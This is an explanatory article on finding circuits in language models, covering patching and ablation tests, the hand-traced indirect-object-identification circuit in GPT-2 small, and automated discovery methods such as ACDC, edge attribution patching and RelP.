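# Finding circuits in language models at scale: manual tracing, automated circuit discovery and sparse coding

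## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until the predictions are good, but it does not show how the network makes any particular prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this by studying the network's internal computation. Much of the research concerns circuits, which are small parts of a model's computation that each account for one behaviour, such as choosing "is" rather than "are" after a singular subject.

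Researchers first traced circuits by hand, one behaviour at a time. This is slow, and each circuit covers very little of what a model can do. Researchers then developed two remedies. In automated circuit discovery, an algorithm picks out the important parts of the model. Sparse coding re-expresses the model's internal activity in units that people have a better chance of understanding. The two are often combined, and both rely on the same definition of a circuit and much the same tests.

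### The transformer as a graph

Almost every current language model is a transformer. Software first splits the text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. At each position, it has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

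The model then applies a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, has 12. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention block has several attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, collects information from the residual stream at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

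An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's stream vector into a longer list of hidden values, applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, and projects the results back down to the width of the stream. Each hidden value, measured after the nonlinear function, is a neuron. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities for the next token.

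What makes circuits possible to draw is that every layer adds to the stream and none overwrites it. Write r for the residual stream at one position, a for the attention block's output and m for the MLP's output. At layer i,

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

and a(i) is itself the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of small transformers on this fact. The stream does no processing of its own. The input to any head or MLP is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components, and a researcher can split that input into separate terms and trace each term to the component that produced it.

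So each component becomes a node, and an edge runs from it to every later component that receives its output. In a plain stack of layers, edges would connect only neighbours. In a transformer, a head in the first layer has a direct edge to the MLP in the last. With one node for each head and each MLP, plus one for the embedding and one for the logits, GPT-2 small comes to 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. (There is one complication. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each block reads it, so the terms add up only after that rescaling. Researchers often treat the scale as fixed.)

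A circuit is a set of nodes and edges in a model's computational graph that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the idea for an image classifier, with neurons or combinations of neurons as the nodes and the weights between them as the edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used whole attention heads as nodes to study how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has since become a standard test case.

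Researchers choose how fine to make the nodes, which can be whole MLP layers, single neurons, or units that a second network has learned. A node can also be tied to a token position. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since it may be useful at one token but not at the next.

### Ablation and patching

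A chosen subgraph is only a hypothesis. Researchers test it by ablation, which means disabling some of the model's nodes to see how this affects the behaviour. Later nodes still need a value in place of each disabled node's output, and the kinds of ablation differ in what that value is.

Zero ablation sets the node's output to zero. This is simple, but it can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour being studied, because a head's output may stay near a constant that later layers depend on. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy.

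Mean ablation replaces the node's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. One name repeats in every IOI sentence, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the repetition, which was the information they wanted to remove.

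Resample ablation replaces a node's value with the value it takes on another prompt. The model can produce this value on real text, whereas a zero or an average may put later layers in a state that no text would cause.

All of these substitutions also work on a single edge. A node's input is the sum of its senders' contributions, so a researcher can replace one sender's contribution to that node without changing the same sender's contribution to any other node.

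Resample ablation belongs to a more general technique, activation patching, which copies a node's value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the value of every node of interest.
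2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one node with its saved value from the clean run.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the node carries information that affects the answer. Repeating the third run for every node shows which ones do.

Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and look for nodes whose replacement breaks the right answer. This is called resample ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls clean-into-corrupted patching "denoising" and corrupted-into-clean patching "noising", and stresses that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a node C gives the right output only if nodes A and B both hold the right information. Restoring A alone does nothing because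 B is still wrong, so denoising one node at a time misses both. Noising finds them, because corrupting either one breaks C. If C instead needs only one of the two, corrupting A does nothing while B still works, so noising one node at a time misses both and denoising finds them. Both arrangements can occur in real transformers, where a later head may depend on an earlier one and some heads are backups that take over when others fail.

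The corrupted prompt has to be chosen as carefully as the direction of patching, because patching reveals only the nodes that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre reveals the nodes that handle the landmark. If the prompt is instead translated into Italian, patching finds the nodes that register the language and may miss those that look up the fact.

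Some early work corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings instead of swapping words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Results with noise had suggested that the important MLPs cluster in the early-middle layers, but the peak there was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. They recommend swapping words because noise seems to push the model into states that never occur on real text, though they call their evidence for this explanation tentative.

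### Measuring the behaviour

These experiments usually measure the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. For the IOI sentence, it is logit(Mary) − logit(John). Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 means that the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

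Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure because logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, to which each component adds its output. A component that pushes towards "Mary" therefore adds roughly the same amount whatever the other components are doing. Probabilities are not linear in this way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only predicts that some name comes next.

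The logit difference can mislead when a patch damages the model indiscriminately. A corrupted prompt usually makes the model strongly favour the wrong answer, so such damage may lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement. Checking the correct and wrong answers' logits separately guards against this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. It should perform the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), leave out nothing important (completeness), and contain nothing superfluous (minimality). Later researchers have mostly kept these ideas but changed the formulas.

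Let m(X) be the average logit difference when the nodes in X work normally and the researcher ablates everything else. M is the full model, C is the circuit, M∖C is the model without the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

and they measure completeness by applying the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

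completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it means the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed.

| Run | Nodes ablated | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | none | 4.0 | |
| Circuit alone | all those outside the circuit | 3.4 | faithfulness 0.85 |
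| Everything but the circuit | all those in the circuit | 0.2 | completeness 0.05 |
| Empty circuit | all | 0.0 | |

Faithfulness is (3.4 − 0.0) / (4.0 − 0.0) = 0.85. The subtraction makes no difference here, but it often does. If the fully ablated model had scored 1.0, the same circuit would get only 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80, because faithfulness excludes any preference that remains when no node is working. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some heads consistently reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so a circuit that omits them may score higher than the full model while leaving part of its behavior unexplained.

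Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness more simply, as the gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's. Their 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, reaching 87% of the full model's performance.

Faithfulness alone does not show that a researcher has found the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can do the whole task. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Ablating that one shows that something was missed, because the model can still do the task using the other.

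Their own completeness test was stricter than the formula above. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave about the same performance. A circuit of 26 nodes has some 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can test only a sample. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) repeats earlier warnings that too small a sample gives unreliable results, and instead tests only the case where K is the entire circuit. This can miss gaps that appear only when part of the circuit is removed.

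Minimality requires that every node in the circuit contribute to its performance. For each node v, there should be some set K of other circuit nodes such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference, meaning that |m(C∖(K∪{v})) − m(C∖K)| is large. The test includes K because two nodes may act as backups for each other, in which case removing either one alone changes little and the importance of each shows only once the other is gone. Every node in the IOI circuit passed, although removing the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

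More recent evaluations often skip this test and plot faithfulness against circuit size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find the components which help the model do the task. The area between the curve and the line at 1, where lower is better, increases with any departure from the full model, including doing better than it. This second measure is the better choice when the aim is to explain everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

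Scores from different papers are not always comparable. For instance, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses probability ratios with no baseline, rather than normalised logit differences. A high score also does not show that the circuit reaches its answer by the same steps as the model.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A circuit can pass all of these tests and still explain little if nobody can tell what its nodes stand for. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in their image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the edge between them stands for 25 possible connections. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition*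 (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the geometry. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If each concept has one of these directions, activating one concept faintly activates others, and the model can tolerate this interference as long as few concepts are active at once. In one experiment, a tiny network had to store five concepts in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the concepts were active often, but stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

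Experiments on tiny networks show only that superposition can happen, and Arora and colleagues have since reported evidence that neurons serve better as nodes than the hypothesis would suggest. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are polysemantic too, so they are not an obvious alternative. If concepts do correspond to directions that span many neurons, those directions are the natural nodes for a circuit, and researchers need a way to find them.

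## Tracing a circuit by hand, and why it does not scale

In 2022 Wang and colleagues published what they believed was the most detailed account yet of how a language model performs a natural task end to end. They worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small, one group of attention heads at a time. The next year a team at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on a model about 600 times larger, with mixed results. Researchers have since automated much of this work, partly because of the difficulties both teams had.

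### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They filled these with random names from a list of 100, common places and common objects, all single tokens so that positions lined up. They also used a version of each template with the first two names swapped. In the example about Mary and John, Mary is the indirect object (IO), and the two mentions of John are S1 and S2, for "subject". END is the last token, "to", where the model has to predict the name.

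Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not whether it acts on the output directly or by way of other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore devised path patching, which tests one sender and one receiver at a time. They paired each IOI sentence with a twin containing three unrelated names, and then:

1. Ran the model on both sentences and saved every head's output.
2. Reran the IOI sentence with all heads frozen at their saved values except the sender, which got its value from the twin, and recorded the input the receiver would now get.
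3. Ran the IOI sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measured the logit difference.

The twin prompt has no repeated name, so it has no right answer. If the logit difference falls a lot, the sender must be passing the receiver information required for the task.

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and tried every head at END as the sender. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops (the first number is the layer and the second the head). These heads attended mostly to Mary, with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered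 the logit of the name they attended to. The researchers guessed that these negative name movers help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

The researchers then asked why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. A head's attention depends on how well a query vector, computed at the current position, matches a key vector at each earlier position. A third vector, the value, holds what the head copies. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, the researchers used path patching to find four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence those queries. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first John, so the researchers named them S-inhibition heads.

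S-inhibition heads pass on two signals: which name is the repeated one, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences with other names or another word order. Let P be 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed. Let T be the same for the name signal, or 0 when the name is an unrelated one. The logit difference was then roughly

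2.31 P + 0.99 T

so position counts for more than twice as much as the name.

These heads attend to the second John, not the first, so some earlier head must already have stored the first John's position there. Path patching into their values found four such heads. Two attend from the second John to the first. The other two are induction heads, a type already known from smaller models, and attend to the token just after the first John. The induction heads rely on previous token heads, which copy information about a token to the position after it. Three more heads with less clear attention patterns were later added to these groups.

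| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about S1 to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At S2, attend to S1 and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and record the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At END, attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 3 | At END, attend to Mary and raise her logit |
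| Negative name mover | 2 | At END, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

Together these 26 heads, of the model's 144, find the name that appears twice, rule it out and output the other one.

The circuit was 87% faithful but did much worse on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class at once, affected the circuit and the full model similarly. But a greedy search that chose heads to remove one at a time found sets whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common. The MLPs also remained unexplained, although ablating every MLP after the first pushes the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name.

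One of the researchers reports a harsher test, called causal scrubbing, in a comment on their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*. The test replaces activations with ones from other prompts wherever the swap should not matter under the proposed explanation. 50% of the logit difference remained when the MLPs were exempt from the test, and 22% remained in a stricter version.

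The account did support a correct prediction. If the model answers by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small favor John, the wrong answer, 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead produced only 0.4% errors. One author devised these prompts in about an hour, though the team admitted that anyone could have found them without the circuit.

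### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion, answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it gets from the text of the right answer to the letter that labels it. The 7-billion-parameter version cannot do this. It picked the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, while the 70-billion version picked it 68% of the time.

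Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, too many to patch one by one, so the team narrowed down the candidates using the fact that the logits are a sum. If a component's output is f, the final matrix is W and the normalisation scale is s, then the component adds Wf/s to the logits. One run per prompt therefore gives the direct effect of all 5,200 heads and MLPs. On average over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive effect on the right letter. Copying those 45 outputs from the run on one question into the run on another recovered most of the accuracy on the first question's answer.

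So the tools for locating components worked at this size. The team then sorted the heads by where they attend and focused on those that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it, which they called correct letter heads. They guessed that these heads use a general notion of "the Nth item in a list". They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, which suggested that the heads were doing something simple.

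Lieberum and colleagues then changed the prompts. New punctuation or a missing introduction made little difference, but when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. They concluded that the heads respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters. They wrote the mechanism out as a few lines of pseudocode, with names such as "item_nums" for the keys, and warned that the names are right only to a first approximation. They did not map most of the circuit that feeds these heads.

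### Researcher time

Lieberum and colleagues, a team of seven, described the last stage of one skill. They called the work "very labor intensive" and urged others to automate it. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, even though GPT-2 is a small model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) also describes human expertise as the bottleneck, and the six published analyses it collects cover between 8 and 64 heads each. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that most circuit studies concern toy tasks. This evidence is testimony from people who did the work, not a measurement of hours.

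### Guesses and templates

A person tracing a circuit has to choose a behaviour, invent prompts that isolate it, and guess what each component does. The IOI researchers called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they had picked a clearly defined task they expected to succeed on. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to explain behaviours that have no neat template.

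Labels also vary with the analyst. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a previous token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The head may still attend mostly to the previous token on the prompts used to find it, but in that case the label depends as much on those prompts as on the head.

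Averaging over templates also hides variation. In the blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that fit one order of the original templates and found that it fails for some names, including Lisa. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended heavily on which name came first, and in Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller changes in wording. Wang and colleagues had mixed both name orders in their data, so their single circuit is probably a blend of different circuits.

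### Units too coarse to name

Both studies used whole heads and whole MLPs as nodes. An S-inhibition head carries two signals at once, and Wang and colleagues could tell them apart only because they had guessed what the signals were and built sentences to separate them. The induction heads were also a surprise, because researchers knew them for continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit they supply a position.

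MLPs are even harder to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues found that most of the 13 MLPs they studied strongly favoured one or two of the four letters, but they could not explain how, because treating an MLP as one node hides which of its neurons are active. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* gives the mixing of tasks within a component as the reason for moving to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set.

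### Backup components

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To make sure they had not missed any name movers, they ablated the three they had found and expected the task to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. Someone relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Researchers now call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers compensate for ablated ones even in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

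Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found that self-repair is common in later layers, usually incomplete, and so variable from token to token that no simple correction would work. Perhaps 30% of it comes from the normalisation step, because removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller number scales up what is left. Another part comes from heads that normally suppress the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to two such heads, the negative name movers.

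Standard importance scores often miss backup heads, because a backup has little effect until another head is removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers already removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model and 50% for chance. But the analyst still has to supply the main heads, so the method can only add to a circuit that someone has already partly traced.

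Larger models may pose a related problem even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. A researcher who reads a component's output directly may therefore be reading something that the next layer removes. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so manual tracing may look more reliable there than it would in most of the other families.

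### What human judgement adds

Working slowly gives people a chance to notice when a test is wrong. In an early version of the IOI study, the researchers ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over IOI sentences, and the duplicate token and induction heads appeared to do almost nothing. The team traced this to the averages, which preserved the repetition that these heads detect. An algorithm using the same averages would have dropped both kinds of head and returned a smaller circuit with a good score.

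A second case concerns the sentences that repeat Mary as well as John. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the published circuit on these sentences and found that it beat the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With a third Mary, the gap grew to 3.17 against 1.23. By inspecting the heads, they traced the circuit's advantage to the evaluation. Ablating everything outside the circuit had cut every route into the duplicate token heads except the one from the second John, so the heads could flag only John, which led the circuit to the right answer.

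The evidence for human skill at grouping and naming heads is more mixed. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and scored groupings of heads by whether heads in the same group could swap weights without changing the output much. On the IOI circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21 and the agent's averaged 0.03, even though Claude had memorised the published answer. But the agent's best runs beat the experts on three of five tasks, and its experiments were the first to cast doubt on the previous token head in Pythia. People seem hardest to replace in designing the tests and questioning their results, so much of the searching and labelling could be automated.

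### The case for a combined approach

These difficulties led to a proposal to search for circuits with algorithms and use sparse coding to obtain the nodes. The proposal depends on six premises. The first four concern the resources required, and they matter only if the last two also hold.

1. Hand tracing cannot cover a large model. The Chinchilla study is the most direct evidence.
2. Algorithms can do the searching. Franco and colleagues' automated method, for one, recovers much of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.
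3. Sparse coding supplies units that people can read, where heads and MLPs do not.
4. The reading that remains can be made cheap. Someone still has to label the units and group them, a slow manual step that *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* proposes handing to a language model.
5. The resulting circuits are true of the model and hold across prompts, including prompts unlike those used to find them.
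6. The circuits cover enough of what a model does to be useful.

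## Automated circuit discovery

Much of the work of tracing a circuit by hand is patching connections one after another to find the ones that matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that automates this step. Later algorithms need far fewer runs of the model, mostly because they estimate the effect of a patch instead of performing the patch.

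### ACDC

The algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts at the output and works backwards, as Wang and colleagues did by hand. The user supplies prompts that show the behaviour, corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. ACDC then:

1. Runs the model on the corrupted prompts and saves every node's output.
2. Goes to the node nearest the output and patches one of its incoming edges, so that the edge carries its corrupted value.
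3. Measures how far the model's predictions now are from those of the full model.
4. Leaves the edge patched for good if this distance has grown by less than τ, and otherwise restores it.
5. Repeats steps 2 to 4 for the node's other incoming edges, and then for every earlier node.

The circuit consists of the edges the algorithm restored. The distance is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

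The best-known result concerns prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. An earlier team had traced the circuit for this greater-than task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. (This total is higher than the 11,611 given earlier because a head's query, key and value now count as separate inputs.) All 68 edges were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues coded the hand-traced circuit with 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. Some of the rest may be superfluous, because the coding connected every component in one group to every component in the next.

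On the IOI task, a run on 50 prompts took eight minutes on one data-centre GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

The results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC over a range of thresholds by how well it separated the edges of hand-traced circuits from all others, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. On the greater-than task, ACDC scored 0.85 when it used KL divergence as its measure, but 0.46 when it used the difference in probability between right and wrong years. The run that found the 68 edges used the probability difference, so its result depended partly on a well-chosen threshold. On one task, the order in which ACDC visited a node's incoming edges also affected the result.

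The order in which ACDC tests inputs affects the circuit it finds, because each test runs on a model altered by earlier decisions. For example, suppose a node computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When x and y are both 1, the output is 1. If ACDC tests x first, setting x to 0 leaves the output at 1, so ACDC drops x. Setting y to 0 as well changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps y. Either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so the circuit will contain whichever one ACDC tests last.

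### Edge attribution patching

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. A larger model has more edges, and each run takes more compute. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced these runs with an estimate in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the fact that a small change in a function's input changes the output by roughly the size of the change times the slope.

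Let L be the measured output, such as the logit difference, and take an edge from a sender u to a receiver v. The sender's output is z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. Expanding L around the clean value and keeping only the first-order term gives

L(edge patched) − L(clean) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂v

where ∂L/∂v is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. If the sender's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

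A receiver's input is a sum, so the same gradient applies to every edge leading into it. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the gradients for all receivers. EAP can therefore score every edge in the model with two forward passes, which supply z and z′, and one backward pass. It then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP picked out the known edges better than ACDC did on two of three tasks with hand-traced circuits. It could do this even though its estimates of individual edges' effects were poor, because it only has to rank the important edges near the top. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice the true size. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better results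 than EAP alone.

Matching a hand-traced circuit is a loose standard. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measured faithfulness instead, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low, though a faithful circuit needs it. EAP also selected many heads with no incoming edges. These heads receive only corrupted input, so the researchers removed them, which left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

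### Where the gradient is flat

EAP uses only the slope at the clean value, which can be misleading if the function levels off there. The normalisation step in a transformer does level off. Suppose that a component writes a number x into the residual stream, positive for a plural subject and negative for a singular one. The rest of the stream contributes a constant 1, and normalisation divides x by the length of the whole:

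y = x / √(x² + 1)

Suppose the logit difference is y, which stays below 1 however large x gets. Let x = 3 on the clean prompt and x = −3 on the corrupted one. Patching takes y from 0.95 to −0.95, a change of −1.90. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in x, −6, by the slope at x = 3, which is only 0.032. This gives an estimate of −0.19, a tenth of the true effect.

Integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input words matter, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean values. With five steps, the points are −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3. The slopes there are 0.115, 0.631, 0.631, 0.115 and 0.032, which average 0.304. The estimate becomes −6 × 0.304 = −1.83.

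*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which changes the function instead. It fixes the divisor at its clean value, √10 or 3.16, and treats y as x / 3.16. The slope is then 0.316 and the estimate is −1.90, which is exactly right because the divisor is the same at 3 and −3. If the corrupted value were 1, the true change would be −0.24, but RelP would give −0.63.

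RelP can also fail where integrated gradients works. GPT-2's neurons use the GELU function, which multiplies its input x by a factor that is close to 0 when x is well below zero and close to 1 when x is well above it. Suppose a neuron's input is −2 on the clean prompt, where the neuron is off, and 3 on the corrupted prompt, where it is on. RelP fixes the factor at its clean value of 0.023, so it treats the neuron as still off on the corrupted prompt.

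| | Normalisation, x from 3 to −3 | GELU neuron, x from −2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −1.90 | 3.04 |
| EAP | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −1.83 | 2.50 |
| RelP | −1.90 | 0.11 |

Hanna and colleagues called their version of integrated gradients EAP-IG. It blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Five blends were enough. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks, and scored higher by 0.2 or more on naming the country for a given capital. On IOI, however, both kinds of circuit levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

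EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true patching effects than EAP's did, though they were not consistently closer to them. EAP-IG also identified the top 50 or so edges more accurately, which matters more for a small circuit. Unlike EAP, it can use KL divergence as its metric. EAP takes gradients only at the clean prompt, where the KL divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero too.

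RelP comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, another older technique for explaining predictions. It holds the normalisation divisor, the GELU factor and each head's attention weights constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with node-level attribution patching, which applies the same first-order estimate to whole nodes. They used 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

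The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it misses any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit affect the name movers in this way. RelP also takes more setup than EAP because its rules have to suit the architecture.

### Learned masks and regression

The methods so far score each edge separately, or one after another. A learned mask considers them together. Every edge gets a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it carries its clean value, 0 means that it carries its corrupted value, and anything between is a blend. Training adjusts these numbers while leaving the model's own weights alone. It minimises

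(distance from the full model's predictions) + λ × (total size of the mask)

so that an edge keeps a high value only if the predictions suffer without it. At the end, the researcher rounds the numbers to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues adapted an early method of this kind, subnetwork probing, which masks nodes instead of edges. As a check, they shuffled the model's weights so that it could no longer do the task, then searched the shuffled model for a circuit that matched the original model's predictions. Subnetwork probing still made some progress, which suggests that a flexible enough mask can build a circuit that the model does not have. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that mask training also needs one parameter per candidate edge and a backward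 pass at every step, and that it may settle on a poor solution.

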